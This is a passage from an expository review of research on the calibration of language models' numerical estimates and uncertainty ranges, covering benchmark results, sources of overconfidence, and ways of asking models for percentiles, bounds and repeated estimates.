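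### Stopping a model from recalling the answer

A test of uncertainty fails if the model has already read the answers. Epstein and colleagues took their Fermi problems from a public collection of Science Olympiad questions, so a model may have seen that it takes about 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. If it gives a narrow range around that figure, it could be recalling the answer rather than judging how accurate its own estimate is.

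Researchers can keep a model from recalling a published answer by calculating statistics that nobody has published. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) does this with records on American health, jobs and company finance. Its program picks up to three conditions at random, selects the records that meet them and averages some quantity across those records. One example is the average weight of adults with diabetes who are over 40, have high cholesterol and take medication for depression. The program discards groups that are too small or too similar to the whole dataset. A model is unlikely to have read the result, but it can estimate it from what it knows about diabetes, age and weight.

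Some of these answers may still be in the training text. Of the 178 statistics, 19 have no conditions, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that figures such as the overall rate of diabetes in the United States are widely reported. The "true" values are also estimates from limited samples. If 40% of a random sample of 500 people have a health condition, the share in the population could easily be 4 percentage points higher or lower. A model that answered "42% to 44%" might be right about the population and still lose points.

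Questions about future events have answers that did not exist when the model was trained. QuantSightBench uses news from September 2025 to January 2026, tests only models whose training data ended earlier, and lets them search about 320,000 older articles. Such questions also resemble the ones people ask about next year's sales. But they expire because, as Renda and colleagues point out, the answers eventually enter newer models' training data.

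It is also hard to ensure that the answer lies in the future. Qin and Andriushchenko filtered out questions that models could answer by recall, yet two of the three examples in their paper look like such questions. One asks how many people had died in the Air India crash by October 2025, although the crash happened that June. The other asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure they had settled in November 2024. A narrow range is appropriate for both, so questions like these can make a model look better at forecasting than it is.

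### When the question hides an assumption

In one question, Hobor and colleagues ask for the percentage of "people from Germany who are extremely high in Conscientiousness", a personality trait that includes orderliness and a sense of duty. Most readers would take "people from Germany" to mean the German population. The cited source for the personality data is *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017), whose participants were volunteers who took an online test in English after finding it through search engines or word of mouth. Their average age across all 22 countries was 28, and they named the country they felt they belonged to most.

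The cut-off for "extremely high" may matter even more. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average, but only 2.3% are more than two above it. By contrast, replacing Germany with France might hardly change the answer, because Kajonius and Mac Giolla found that country explained less than 2% of the variation in personality traits.

Suppose a model assumes the stricter cut-off and gives a 90% range of 1.5% to 3.5%. The range scores about 0.8 if the test uses the same cut-off and about 31 if it uses the looser one. The second score would suggest extreme overconfidence, although the model's estimate of the trait's distribution might be very accurate. The error comes from the cut-off, which the model had to assume because the question didn't specify one.

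A range wide enough for both cut-offs would improve the model's expected score without helping a user who meant only one of them. Asking which one the user meant would be better. Hobor and colleagues considered requests for clarification appropriate when a model was unsure, but counted them as invalid answers. They do not report how many ranges missed because the model and the question used different definitions, so their coverage figures may partly measure how well models guessed what the questions meant.

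More exact wording removes much of the problem. QuantSightBench supplies criteria for settling each question, including the units. Renda and colleagues tell models to express uncertainty about the average for the whole group, not the variation between individuals. Without that instruction, a model might give 50 to 120 kilograms for the average weight of adults, a range that covers most adults but is far too wide for their average.

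However, users seldom ask such exact questions, and exact questions alone can't test whether a model notices when a detail is missing. Researchers could test this with derived statistics, because they have the underlying records. They could ask a vague question, let the model state its own cut-off, and calculate the true percentage for that cut-off before scoring the range.

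## How well models' ranges have matched reality

When researchers have compared language models' ranges with known answers, the ranges have usually been too narrow. The table shows results from three tests published between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Test | Model | Requested coverage | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, Fermi problems | Average over several small models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
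| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, news forecasts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, news forecasts | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |

The last column estimates roughly how many times wider a model's ranges needed to be, so that tests of 90% and 99% ranges can be compared. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that all of a model's ranges are too narrow by the same factor. A 90% range should then extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage of 79.1% corresponds to 1.256 standard deviations, so its ranges needed to be about 1.3 times as wide (1.645 / 1.256).

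Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage of the 11 models in one test. In another test of 11 models, by Hobor and colleagues, coverage ranged from 9% to 44% depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

### Asking for more certainty

The small models that Epstein and colleagues tested gave ranges that were barely wider at 99% than at 90%. A model that used the requested probability correctly would have widened them much more. The researchers used 500 Fermi problems, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth if all humans together weigh a trillion pounds. The answer in the key is 10¹¹. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model gave each bound as a whole power of ten, in replies of fewer than 256 tokens.

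GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. The format may have contributed to this low coverage, because the model could not widen a range by less than a factor of ten.

Larger models adjust their ranges more in response to the probability requested. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three widened their ranges as the target rose, but not by enough, so their coverage (the share of ranges that contained the true value) fell further below the target. Naming a probability also raised GPT-5.4's coverage, from 68% when the prompt named none to 75% when it asked for 90% ranges.

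### Why the results differ so much

Two of the tests included Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% ranges contained 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% ranges contained 65% to 73% of the news outcomes, depending on how much it reasoned. Differences between models alone therefore can't explain the gap between the two tests.

Access to information is one likely reason. Opus had only its memory for the population statistics, but it also had a short background note for the news questions. Qin and Andriushchenko tested models with the question alone, with the question and background, and with the ability to search an archive of news articles. Background generally improved coverage, and search improved it further. The open models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 gained most from search, while the leading commercial models gained little.

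The definition of the target matters too. The news questions came with criteria for deciding the answer, whereas the population question about conscientiousness did not specify a cut-off. Some of the news answers were already public, which could have raised coverage. Neither study measured how much these differences affected coverage.

Capability also matters. Of the two Claude models in the table, Haiku 4.5 had a typical error of about 90% of the true value, against 23% for Opus 4.5, but Haiku's ranges were not nearly wide enough to make up for its larger errors. In the news test, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, though some gains were tiny. GPT-5.4's ranges covered 75.3% of outcomes and GPT-5.1's covered 74.6%, a difference well within chance, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide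 but covered only 68% of outcomes, so a model with poor coverage may have wide ranges that are in the wrong place.

### Worth about five records

Renda and colleagues measured how much data a model's estimate is worth. They asked six models, all from 2025 or earlier, for full probability distributions for 178 statistics, and compared the models with crude estimates made from only five randomly drawn data points. For the average weight of a particular group of patients, for example, the crude estimate would be the average weight of five patients drawn at random from that group.

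Most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-record estimate, and some were much larger. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than one based on a random sample.

| Subject | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |

The finance result did not change with the larger sample, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even a sample of 30 can give a misleading average. Salaries vary much less, so a handful of job advertisements already gives a good estimate and a model adds little.

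A model's estimate can be useful even when it is no more accurate than an estimate from five real records. When the researchers updated o4-mini's distribution with five real records, the result was closer to the truth than the five records alone in about 70% of cases in each subject. A café owner might similarly do well to start with a model's figure and update it with till records from a few cafés.

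The distributions were too narrow for health and finance, but for jobs the models were underconfident, meaning that the true values fell closer to their estimates than the stated uncertainty implied. The job estimates were also less accurate than the five-record baseline, so a model can know little about a subject and still state its uncertainty accurately, or even overstate it.

Hobor and colleagues drew 100 of their questions from the same jobs website, Glassdoor, and report overconfidence across all their subjects. The studies used different models, questions and formats. Renda and colleagues asked each model to choose a type of distribution and explain its uncertainty, while Hobor and colleagues asked for three numbers. Either the format or the models could explain the disagreement.

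### Too low, too high, too large

A range also misses the true value when its centre is badly wrong. On questions from a US health survey, the models that Hobor and colleagues tested gave a median estimate of 18.0%, but the true median was 40.3%. The models seem to have assumed that health conditions are rare.

The researchers also compared the models with a rule that always answers "50%". The models' estimates were closer to the true rate than the rule's for 97.5% of conditions affecting less than 20% of people, but for only 57.8% of those affecting more than half. Part of this contrast is built into the comparison, because any estimate below 50% beats the rule when the true rate is 10%, but only estimates between 50% and 70% do when it is 60%. The low median is therefore better evidence of a bias than this contrast is.

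Renda and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' estimates tended to be too high in all three subjects. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' distributions, where calibrated distributions would have exactly a quarter. The direction of the error seems to depend on the questions, so a user can't fix a model's health estimates by always adjusting them upwards.

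The models' ranges in the news test were especially poor at covering large quantities. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several contained less than half of the latter. The models may have tended to underestimate large numbers, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found with Fermi problems. However, some of the decline may be due to bias introduced by grouping the questions by their true answers, as Qin and Andriushchenko did.

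### Longer reasoning

Many models can write out more or less reasoning before they answer, and developers offer settings such as low, medium and high effort. A higher setting would be useful here if it produced better-calibrated ranges. In the news test, with background supplied, coverage changed with the effort setting as follows.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
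| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Three of the four models improved between low and high effort, but with 1,000 questions each figure has a margin of almost 3 points either way. Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than that. (Since every setting used the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might reveal smaller gains.)

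Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort. Across nine reasoning models, the ranges widened but did not contain the true value significantly more often. GPT-5.2 was an exception on accuracy, as its typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro appeared to get worse, but at low effort they had answered fewer and easier questions. Renda and colleagues likewise report that changing o4-mini's effort made no important difference.

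Claude Opus 4.5's typical error on the population statistics was about 23% at all three settings, while its coverage on the news questions rose by 7 points. Reasoning may help when a model has evidence to work through but do little when it can only go over what it remembers. In the café example, an hour of thought would not reveal how many residents buy coffee, but it might help a model make good use of a survey. This explanation is a guess based mainly on one model.

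### Web search

Search improved coverage in the news test, but Hobor and colleagues found that it made estimates of population statistics worse. They gave four models up to five web searches per question and compared the answers with the same models' answers from memory. The search-assisted estimate was closer only 39.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

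They suggest that search results may interfere with a model's existing knowledge. The kind of question probably matters too. An article about the silver market can help a model forecast the silver deficit. But the population questions were about statistics the researchers had calculated themselves, so a search was likely to find a published figure for a different group, year or definition. A model that uses such a figure may give a worse estimate than it would have from memory. The experiment had only 25 questions per dataset, and the published comparison covers the estimates, not how often the ranges contained the truth.

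Ranges can also be less reliable when a model has searched a lot. In the news test, coverage was about 86% when a model had stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it had needed five. Models probably searched longer when the answer was hard to find and then failed to widen their ranges enough, so the extra searching itself may not have caused the misses.

### Seeing only part of the distribution

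To explain why coverage hardly rises with the requested confidence level, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer but, on each attempt, has access to only part of it and treats that part as the whole. They call this a "perception tunnel".

Let β be the share of the distribution in the slice. The slice starts at a random point, and the model reports the range that would be right if nothing lay outside it. If the full distribution is calibrated, the chance that a range with a stated probability of 1 − α contains the truth is

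coverage = β × (1 − α)

For example, suppose the model's full distribution for the coffee estimate has a median of 52 million cups and a 90% range of 23 to 116 million. On one attempt, the model draws on only the part between the 10th and 75th percentiles, so β is 0.65. For a 90% range, it leaves out 5% of that part at each end. Its lower bound is therefore at 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.1325, or about the 13th percentile of the full distribution, and its upper bound is at about the 72nd.

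| Requested probability | Range from the full distribution | Range from the slice | Chance that the slice's range is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37–72 million | 38–58 million | 33% |
| 90% | 23–116 million | 30–69 million | 59% |
| 99% | 15–183 million | 28–72 million | 64% |

When the requested confidence level rises from 90% to 99%, the range should widen enormously, but the model adds only a few million cups at either end. Its coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested level, because it doesn't account for the rest of the distribution.

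With β at 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, quite close to GPT-4o-mini's actual 63%, 59% and 64%, which each have a margin of error of about 4 points. A simpler theory, that the model makes all its ranges too narrow by the same factor, fits much worse. Given 63% coverage at a 90% target, it predicts 84% at a 99% target.

But the results would look similar if the model ignored the requested percentage and wrote whatever range seemed natural. Asking for 50% ranges would distinguish the two explanations, because the slice theory predicts coverage of about 33%, while a model that ignores the percentage would stay near 62%.

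Another test, which Epstein and colleagues did not run, would be to repeat the question. The slice should start somewhere different each time, so the lower bound of a 90% range for coffee should vary between about 21 and 45 million cups. If twenty attempts all gave a lower bound near 30 million, the theory would be wrong. If the bounds did vary as predicted, repetition would also correct the ranges. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds would approach the ends of the correct 90% range, whatever the size of the slice. For coffee, that would give 23 to 116 million cups.

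The theory may fail the second test, at least as a full explanation. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, repeated answers to the same Fermi problem varied little compared with the size of their errors. Those answers were single numbers from other models, but they suggest that a model's whole distribution can be far from the true value, in which case even a range that reflected all of it could miss. The theory is also harder to accept for the worst results. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage of 9.5% would imply a slice of only a tenth of its distribution, and its answers to a repeated question should then vary almost as widely as its errors.

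### Other explanations

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that a model becomes too certain by committing itself to one line of reasoning. If it writes that half of residents buy coffee out, it may treat that guess as settled when it sets its range. In the earlier calculation, this would narrow the range from 23–116 million to 26–104 million, because only the number of cups would still count as uncertain. They measure the effect as

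entropy of the answer before reasoning − average entropy of the answer after reasoning

Entropy should also fall when reasoning is good, because working through a problem should make a model more certain. Lower entropy therefore indicates overconfidence only if accuracy doesn't rise enough to match the added certainty. Entropy also predicts the wrong result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose coverage of news outcomes improved with longer reasoning.

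Another possibility is that models trust an answer too much because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, they totaled 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the options as a user's answers and 198% to 315% when it presented them as the model's own. Researchers could test estimates in a similar way by asking for a range around "52 million cups" and attributing that figure to the user in some prompts and the model in others. If the ranges around the user's figure were wider, asking for the range in a separate conversation might help.

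### People's ranges are too narrow too

People are often too certain that they know the truth, which psychologists call overprecision. In experiments from the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, but the ranges missed about 40% of the time. The small models missed at a similar rate on Fermi problems, but the questions were different, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or models are better calibrated.

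People also show a "hard-easy effect", in which they are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 11 models, the newest from 2025. Its LifeEval test reverses the usual task by fixing the width of the range and asking for the probability that it contains the answer. The test gives the model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the correct probability for each guess, so the score does not depend on when any one person happens to die.

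| Margin around the guess | Average stated confidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by too little, so they were badly overconfident when the margin was narrow and underconfident when it was wide.

Claude Haiku 3, an old chat model, stated almost the same confidence regardless of difficulty. Five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty. The correlation between their stated confidence and the correct probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was also nearly right, at 53.5% against a correct average of 54.2%. However, these models were mostly larger and newer, so reasoning may not be the only cause of their better results.

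Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation for the hard-easy effect. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, even without vanity or wishful thinking. The same effect could help explain why ranges had worse coverage on news questions that needed many searches.

Models may resemble people only in part. According to Hobor and colleagues' summary, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became less biased when they were unsure, while models became more biased. The models were also more overconfident than people overall, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. Like most comparisons with people, the study measured confidence in chosen answers, not how often numerical ranges contained the truth.

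### Do ranges widen when they should?

Ranges that are too narrow can still be informative if they are wider on questions where the model's estimates are less accurate. Qin and Andriushchenko report this pattern in all 11 of their models, though some widened their ranges much more than others.

The measure probably exaggerates the link between the width of a model's range and the error at its midpoint, because it divides both by the true value. For a range of 50 to 150, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0 if the true value is 100, but they are 10 and 9 if the true value is 10. The two figures can therefore rise together even if a model gives the same range every time. Dividing by the model's own estimate would have been a fairer test.

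Renda and colleagues found that a model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its errors on health questions, but not necessarily on jobs or company finance. So if a model gives a wide range for one market and a narrow range for another, readers can't safely assume that the narrower one is more accurate.

### Good estimates with narrow ranges

Models can give accurate estimates but unreliable ranges. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave panels of models a description of an AI agent and the results of other agents, then asked them to estimate how often the agent had succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The averaged estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically within about 5 or 6 percentage points of the true rate. But the panellists' "plausibility ranges" contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz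 warn readers not to treat these ranges as calibrated.

Results for models released since mid-2026 are scarce. The best evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models received invented but realistic datasets, each with a story describing what influences what, and could write and run code. Many of the tasks were to estimate how strongly one quantity affects another. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects.

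All twelve models gave 95% ranges that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Across all 2,231 ranges, coverage was 39%. It was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the models had to reconstruct important quantities from the noisiest measurements. GPT-6 Astra was the best at recognising when the data were insufficient to answer a question, but it ranked only fourth on the harder of two exams because its ranges were weaker than its estimates.

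In 72% of the cases where a range missed the true value, the estimate was within 25% of that value but the range was too narrow. Typically, these ranges would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. In most of the other misses, the estimate was off by more than 25%.

The models usually calculated their ranges with standard statistical methods, and those that succeeded used much the same methods as those that failed. These methods mainly capture chance variation in a sample and can leave out the uncertainty from correcting a noisy measurement or choosing one method over another. A survey of 10,000 residents could likewise give a very narrow range for coffee sales even if most of them misremembered how much they drink.

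These results do not show how well the newest models would judge an estimate made from memory, because Leban and colleagues gave the models the data. No comparable coverage figures seem to exist for Gemini 4. The tests with Fermi problems, population statistics and news forecasts all used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

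## Asking a model for its uncertainty

Models' ranges are usually too narrow, so a user might hope to get better ones by changing the request. The table shows six ways to ask about café coffee. The replies come from an imaginary model with perfectly consistent beliefs, so every request that leads to a 90% range leads to the same one.

| Request | Reply | How it becomes a 90% range |
|---|---|---|
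| A 90% range | 23 to 116 million cups | It already is one |
| Five percentiles (5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th) | 23, 37, 52, 72 and 116 million | Take the 5th and the 95th |
| A named distribution with its parameters | Lognormal, with a median of 52 million and a standard deviation of a factor of 1.63 | Divide and multiply the median by 1.63 to the power 1.645, which is 2.23 |
| A lower and an upper bound, asked separately | 95% sure of more than 23 million, and 95% sure of less than 116 million | Join the two bounds |
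| A list of assumptions with a range for each | 33–75% of residents buy coffee out, and each buys 1–4 cups a week | Add the squared logarithms of the factors |
| What would make the estimate wrong | "Many buyers may go only once a month" | It doesn't, but it may reveal an input that needs a wider range |

The 5th percentile is the value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Real models are less consistent than this one, so the choice of request can change the range.

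### Naming the probability

Researchers who ask a model directly for its uncertainty request the numbers in different orders. Hobor and colleagues asked for "value, lower, upper", while Qin and Andriushchenko asked for the lower bound, the median and then the upper bound. A value written first could act as an anchor for both bounds, but neither study tested whether the order matters.

Better evidence supports naming a probability in the request. Qin and Andriushchenko asked two models the same news questions with and without a request for 90% ranges.

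| Model | Measure | No probability named | 90% named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Interval score (lower is better) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coverage | 67.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interval score (lower is better) | 10.7 | 7.0 |

Without a named probability, GPT-5.4 may have been giving ranges that should be right about two-thirds of the time, so the 68% coverage doesn't prove overconfidence. But a reader can't tell what probability such a range represents, which is reason enough to name one.

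Asking for 95% ranges would help a little with larger models, but not enough to get 90% coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. Coverage was at least 11 points short at 90%, and the shortfall grew at 95%, so even the 95% ranges contained well under 90% of the outcomes. The interval score improved at higher targets for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 but got worse for Gemini 3 Pro.

Telling a model to be calibrated is not enough. In the main news test, the prompt described the model as "a calibrated forecasting assistant" and told it to use wide ranges if it found no relevant articles. Still, none of the 11 models reached 90% coverage.

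### Percentiles and named distributions

Renda and colleagues compared three more detailed requests, using OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. One request was for the parameters of a named distribution. Another was for the five percentiles in the table above, and the last was for a best guess and a standard deviation. The researchers also varied the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that comes before the user's question, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. (For o4-mini, they varied the reasoning effort instead of the temperature.)

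None of these changes meaningfully affected accuracy. System prompts and temperature made no important difference to calibration either, but the type of request did. Asking for a distribution's parameters worked best for o4-mini, while asking for percentiles worked best for GPT-4o.

Renda and colleagues attribute both results to wider distributions. The models were mostly overconfident, so whichever request made a model express more uncertainty tended to improve its calibration. A model's calibration could improve this way without the model getting better at identifying which of its estimates were poor. On a subject where its ranges were already wide enough, the same widening would make its calibration worse.

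One of their calibration measures is also a poor test of 90% ranges. It divides each distribution into quarters and adds up how far the share of true values in each quarter is from 25%. If the shares were 40%, 20%, 15% and 25%, the measure would be 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.30. The distributions could get a perfect score of 0 and still have far too many true values beyond their 5th and 95th percentiles.

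The prompts differed in more than answer format. The bell-curve prompt included instructions to propose at least three candidate distributions, work out the 68% and 95% ranges for each, and consider extreme cases. The percentile prompt included instructions to state assumptions and note the limits of the model's information. Some of the difference in calibration may come from these extra steps.

A named distribution gives a probability for every possible value, but it also introduces new sources of error. An ordinary bell curve can imply negative coffee sales. A lognormal distribution avoids this, but the user has to know whether its standard deviation is in cups or on the logarithmic scale. Units can cause errors even when no logarithmic scale is involved. Renda and colleagues dropped the small model Llama 3.1 8B from their main analysis because it misread units, which put its average error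 orders of magnitude above the other models'.

Asking for more detail can also make the estimates worse. Jhang compared two prompts for probability problems with known answers. Both asked for five estimates, but one also asked for a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from the model writing worse estimates when asked for weights. The effect could be different for quantities that aren't probabilities, such as coffee sales.

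### Asking for one bound at a time

According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence. The two requests are mathematically equivalent, because being 90% sure of each bound leaves a 10% chance on either side of the range and an 80% chance inside it. Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they estimate each bound separately. For example, someone estimating coffee sales may think of residents who drink only tea when looking for a low figure, and of commuters when looking for a high one.

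Making people consider every possible value also helps. In a dissertation on overprecision, Haran notes that people's 90% ranges typically contain the correct answer only about half the time. In Haran's method, the questioner divides all possible values into intervals (under 10 million cups, 10 to 20 million, 20 to 40 million and so on), and the person gives a probability for each. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. However, the questioner's choice of intervals may suggest where the answer lies.

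No published test seems to have compared asking language models for separate bounds with asking for a single range. The percentile prompt used by Renda and colleagues comes closest, but it asks for all five values in one reply, so the lower values are already in the model's context when it writes the upper ones. A proper test would ask for each bound in its own conversation and define the quantity the same way in both.

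### Ranges for the assumptions

Asking for a range for each assumption makes an estimate easier to check, since a reader who knows that few residents buy four coffees a week can replace that figure. But it does not correct a model's overconfidence. Suppose the model's ranges for both coffee inputs are half as wide as they should be on a logarithmic scale. The factor would be 1.22 instead of 1.5 for the share of residents, and 1.41 instead of 2 for the number of cups. The combined factor would be 1.49 instead of 2.23, giving a range of 35 to 78 million cups. If errors follow a bell curve, a range like this contains the true value 59% of the time instead of 90%.

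The combined range also doesn't account for anything missing from the list, such as visitors to the city. Listing the inputs before the total can make an estimate less accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found this when they made small models build their answers from separate factors. Stronger models may choose better factors, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

### What would make the estimate wrong

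A user can also ask the model what its estimate depends on most. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer this in advance. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 events from a public forecasting site, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy.

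For each basketball game, a model read scouting reports on both teams and predicted the cruxes, meaning the points on which its forecasts would differ. The same model then made nine separate forecasts, each based on one report per team, and these showed the actual cruxes. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while an actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

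The researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those that the same evidence would settle. They then randomly reassigned the cruxes between the two lists to estimate how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source. The original lists overlapped less than the reshuffled ones. This means that the cruxes the models named in advance differed systematically from the actual sources of disagreement between their forecasts, not that the models did worse than blind guessing. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

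For coffee, it is therefore more reliable to collect several separate estimates and compare their inputs. If one estimate uses one cup a week and another uses four, while all of them put the share of buyers near 50%, the number of cups deserves the most attention. This comparison can't reveal an assumption that every estimate shares, such as the inclusion of petrol stations. Reber and colleagues studied only yes-or-no questions, and the cruxes of a numerical estimate may be easier to predict because the formula lists its inputs.

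### Taking the median of several guesses

Separate answers can also improve the estimate itself. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. They collected 30 answers to each question and compared four ways of choosing a final figure. The table shows the average error on 15 questions about objects in containers, as a multiple of the true value.

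| Who guessed | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median did best for all ten models. On questions about events in 2024 and on state results in that year's US presidential election, the median of five answers was more accurate than the most common answer among 30.

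The size of the improvement depends heavily on how Chuang and colleagues measured error. A guess of zero always has an error of 1, while a guess ten times too high has an error of 9. A few enormous guesses can greatly inflate the mean error, as they did for GPT-3.5, but have little effect on the median. By the same measure, the median guesses of five of the ten models were no better than answering zero every time.

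Containers may also be an unusually good case, because Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining repeated answers barely helps except with containers. The election forecasts were more typical, because the median still leaned towards the Democrats. In a further test on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median's advantage was less consistent.

### Why the spread of answers is too small

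The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a model's repeated answers would usually be too narrow, because it reflects only the sampling spread and leaves out the error that all the answers share.

The shared proportion of the error variance, ρ, shows roughly how bad this would be. If each model's errors follow a bell curve and its answers scatter equally widely on every question, a 90% range based on the sampling spread extends 1.645 × √(1 − ρ) either side of the centre, measured in standard deviations of the total error. The error of the centre itself has a standard deviation of √ρ on the same scale. The chance that the range contains the truth is therefore

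coverage = 2Φ(1.645 × √((1 − ρ) / ρ)) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For the median model in the Fermi experiments, ρ was 0.906, so

coverage = 2Φ(1.645 × 0.322) − 1 = 2Φ(0.53) − 1 = 40%

The ranges would need to be about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale to reach 90%. Collecting more answers would only measure the same narrow spread more precisely. Raising the temperature would widen the spread, but finding the right setting would require questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues describe such a procedure but did not run it because it requires so many answers.

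### Combining repeated ranges

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of its probability distribution each time it answers. If so, a user can correct its 90% ranges by asking for the range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds.

Suppose each slice covers 65% of the full distribution. Its starting point is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 35%. The model leaves out 5% of the slice at the lower end, which is 3.25% of the full distribution, so its lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points. The 5th percentile of those bounds is

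3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%

The lower bound of a 90% range belongs at the 5% point, and the same calculation gives 5% for a slice of any size. The method doesn't need hundreds of answers, because under the theory the lowest of twenty lower bounds falls on average at the 4.9% point.

The adjustment also works only if the full distribution is sound, and Epstein and colleagues report no experiment testing the adjustment. If a model gives nearly the same bounds every time, the adjustment will have almost no effect.

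### Using token probabilities

Some services let users see the probabilities of the tokens a model might write, which makes repeated sampling unnecessary for short answers. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer Fermi problems with only the exponent of a power of ten, and collected the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. For a question about cups of coffee, the probabilities might be 55% for 7 (10 million cups), 30% for 8, 10% for 6, 4% for 9 and 1% for 5. To build a 90% range, the method selects whole-number exponents, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes 90%. Here it selects 7, 8 and 6, so the range is 1 million to 100 million cups.

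| Requested coverage | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage from token probabilities | Score of written ranges | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
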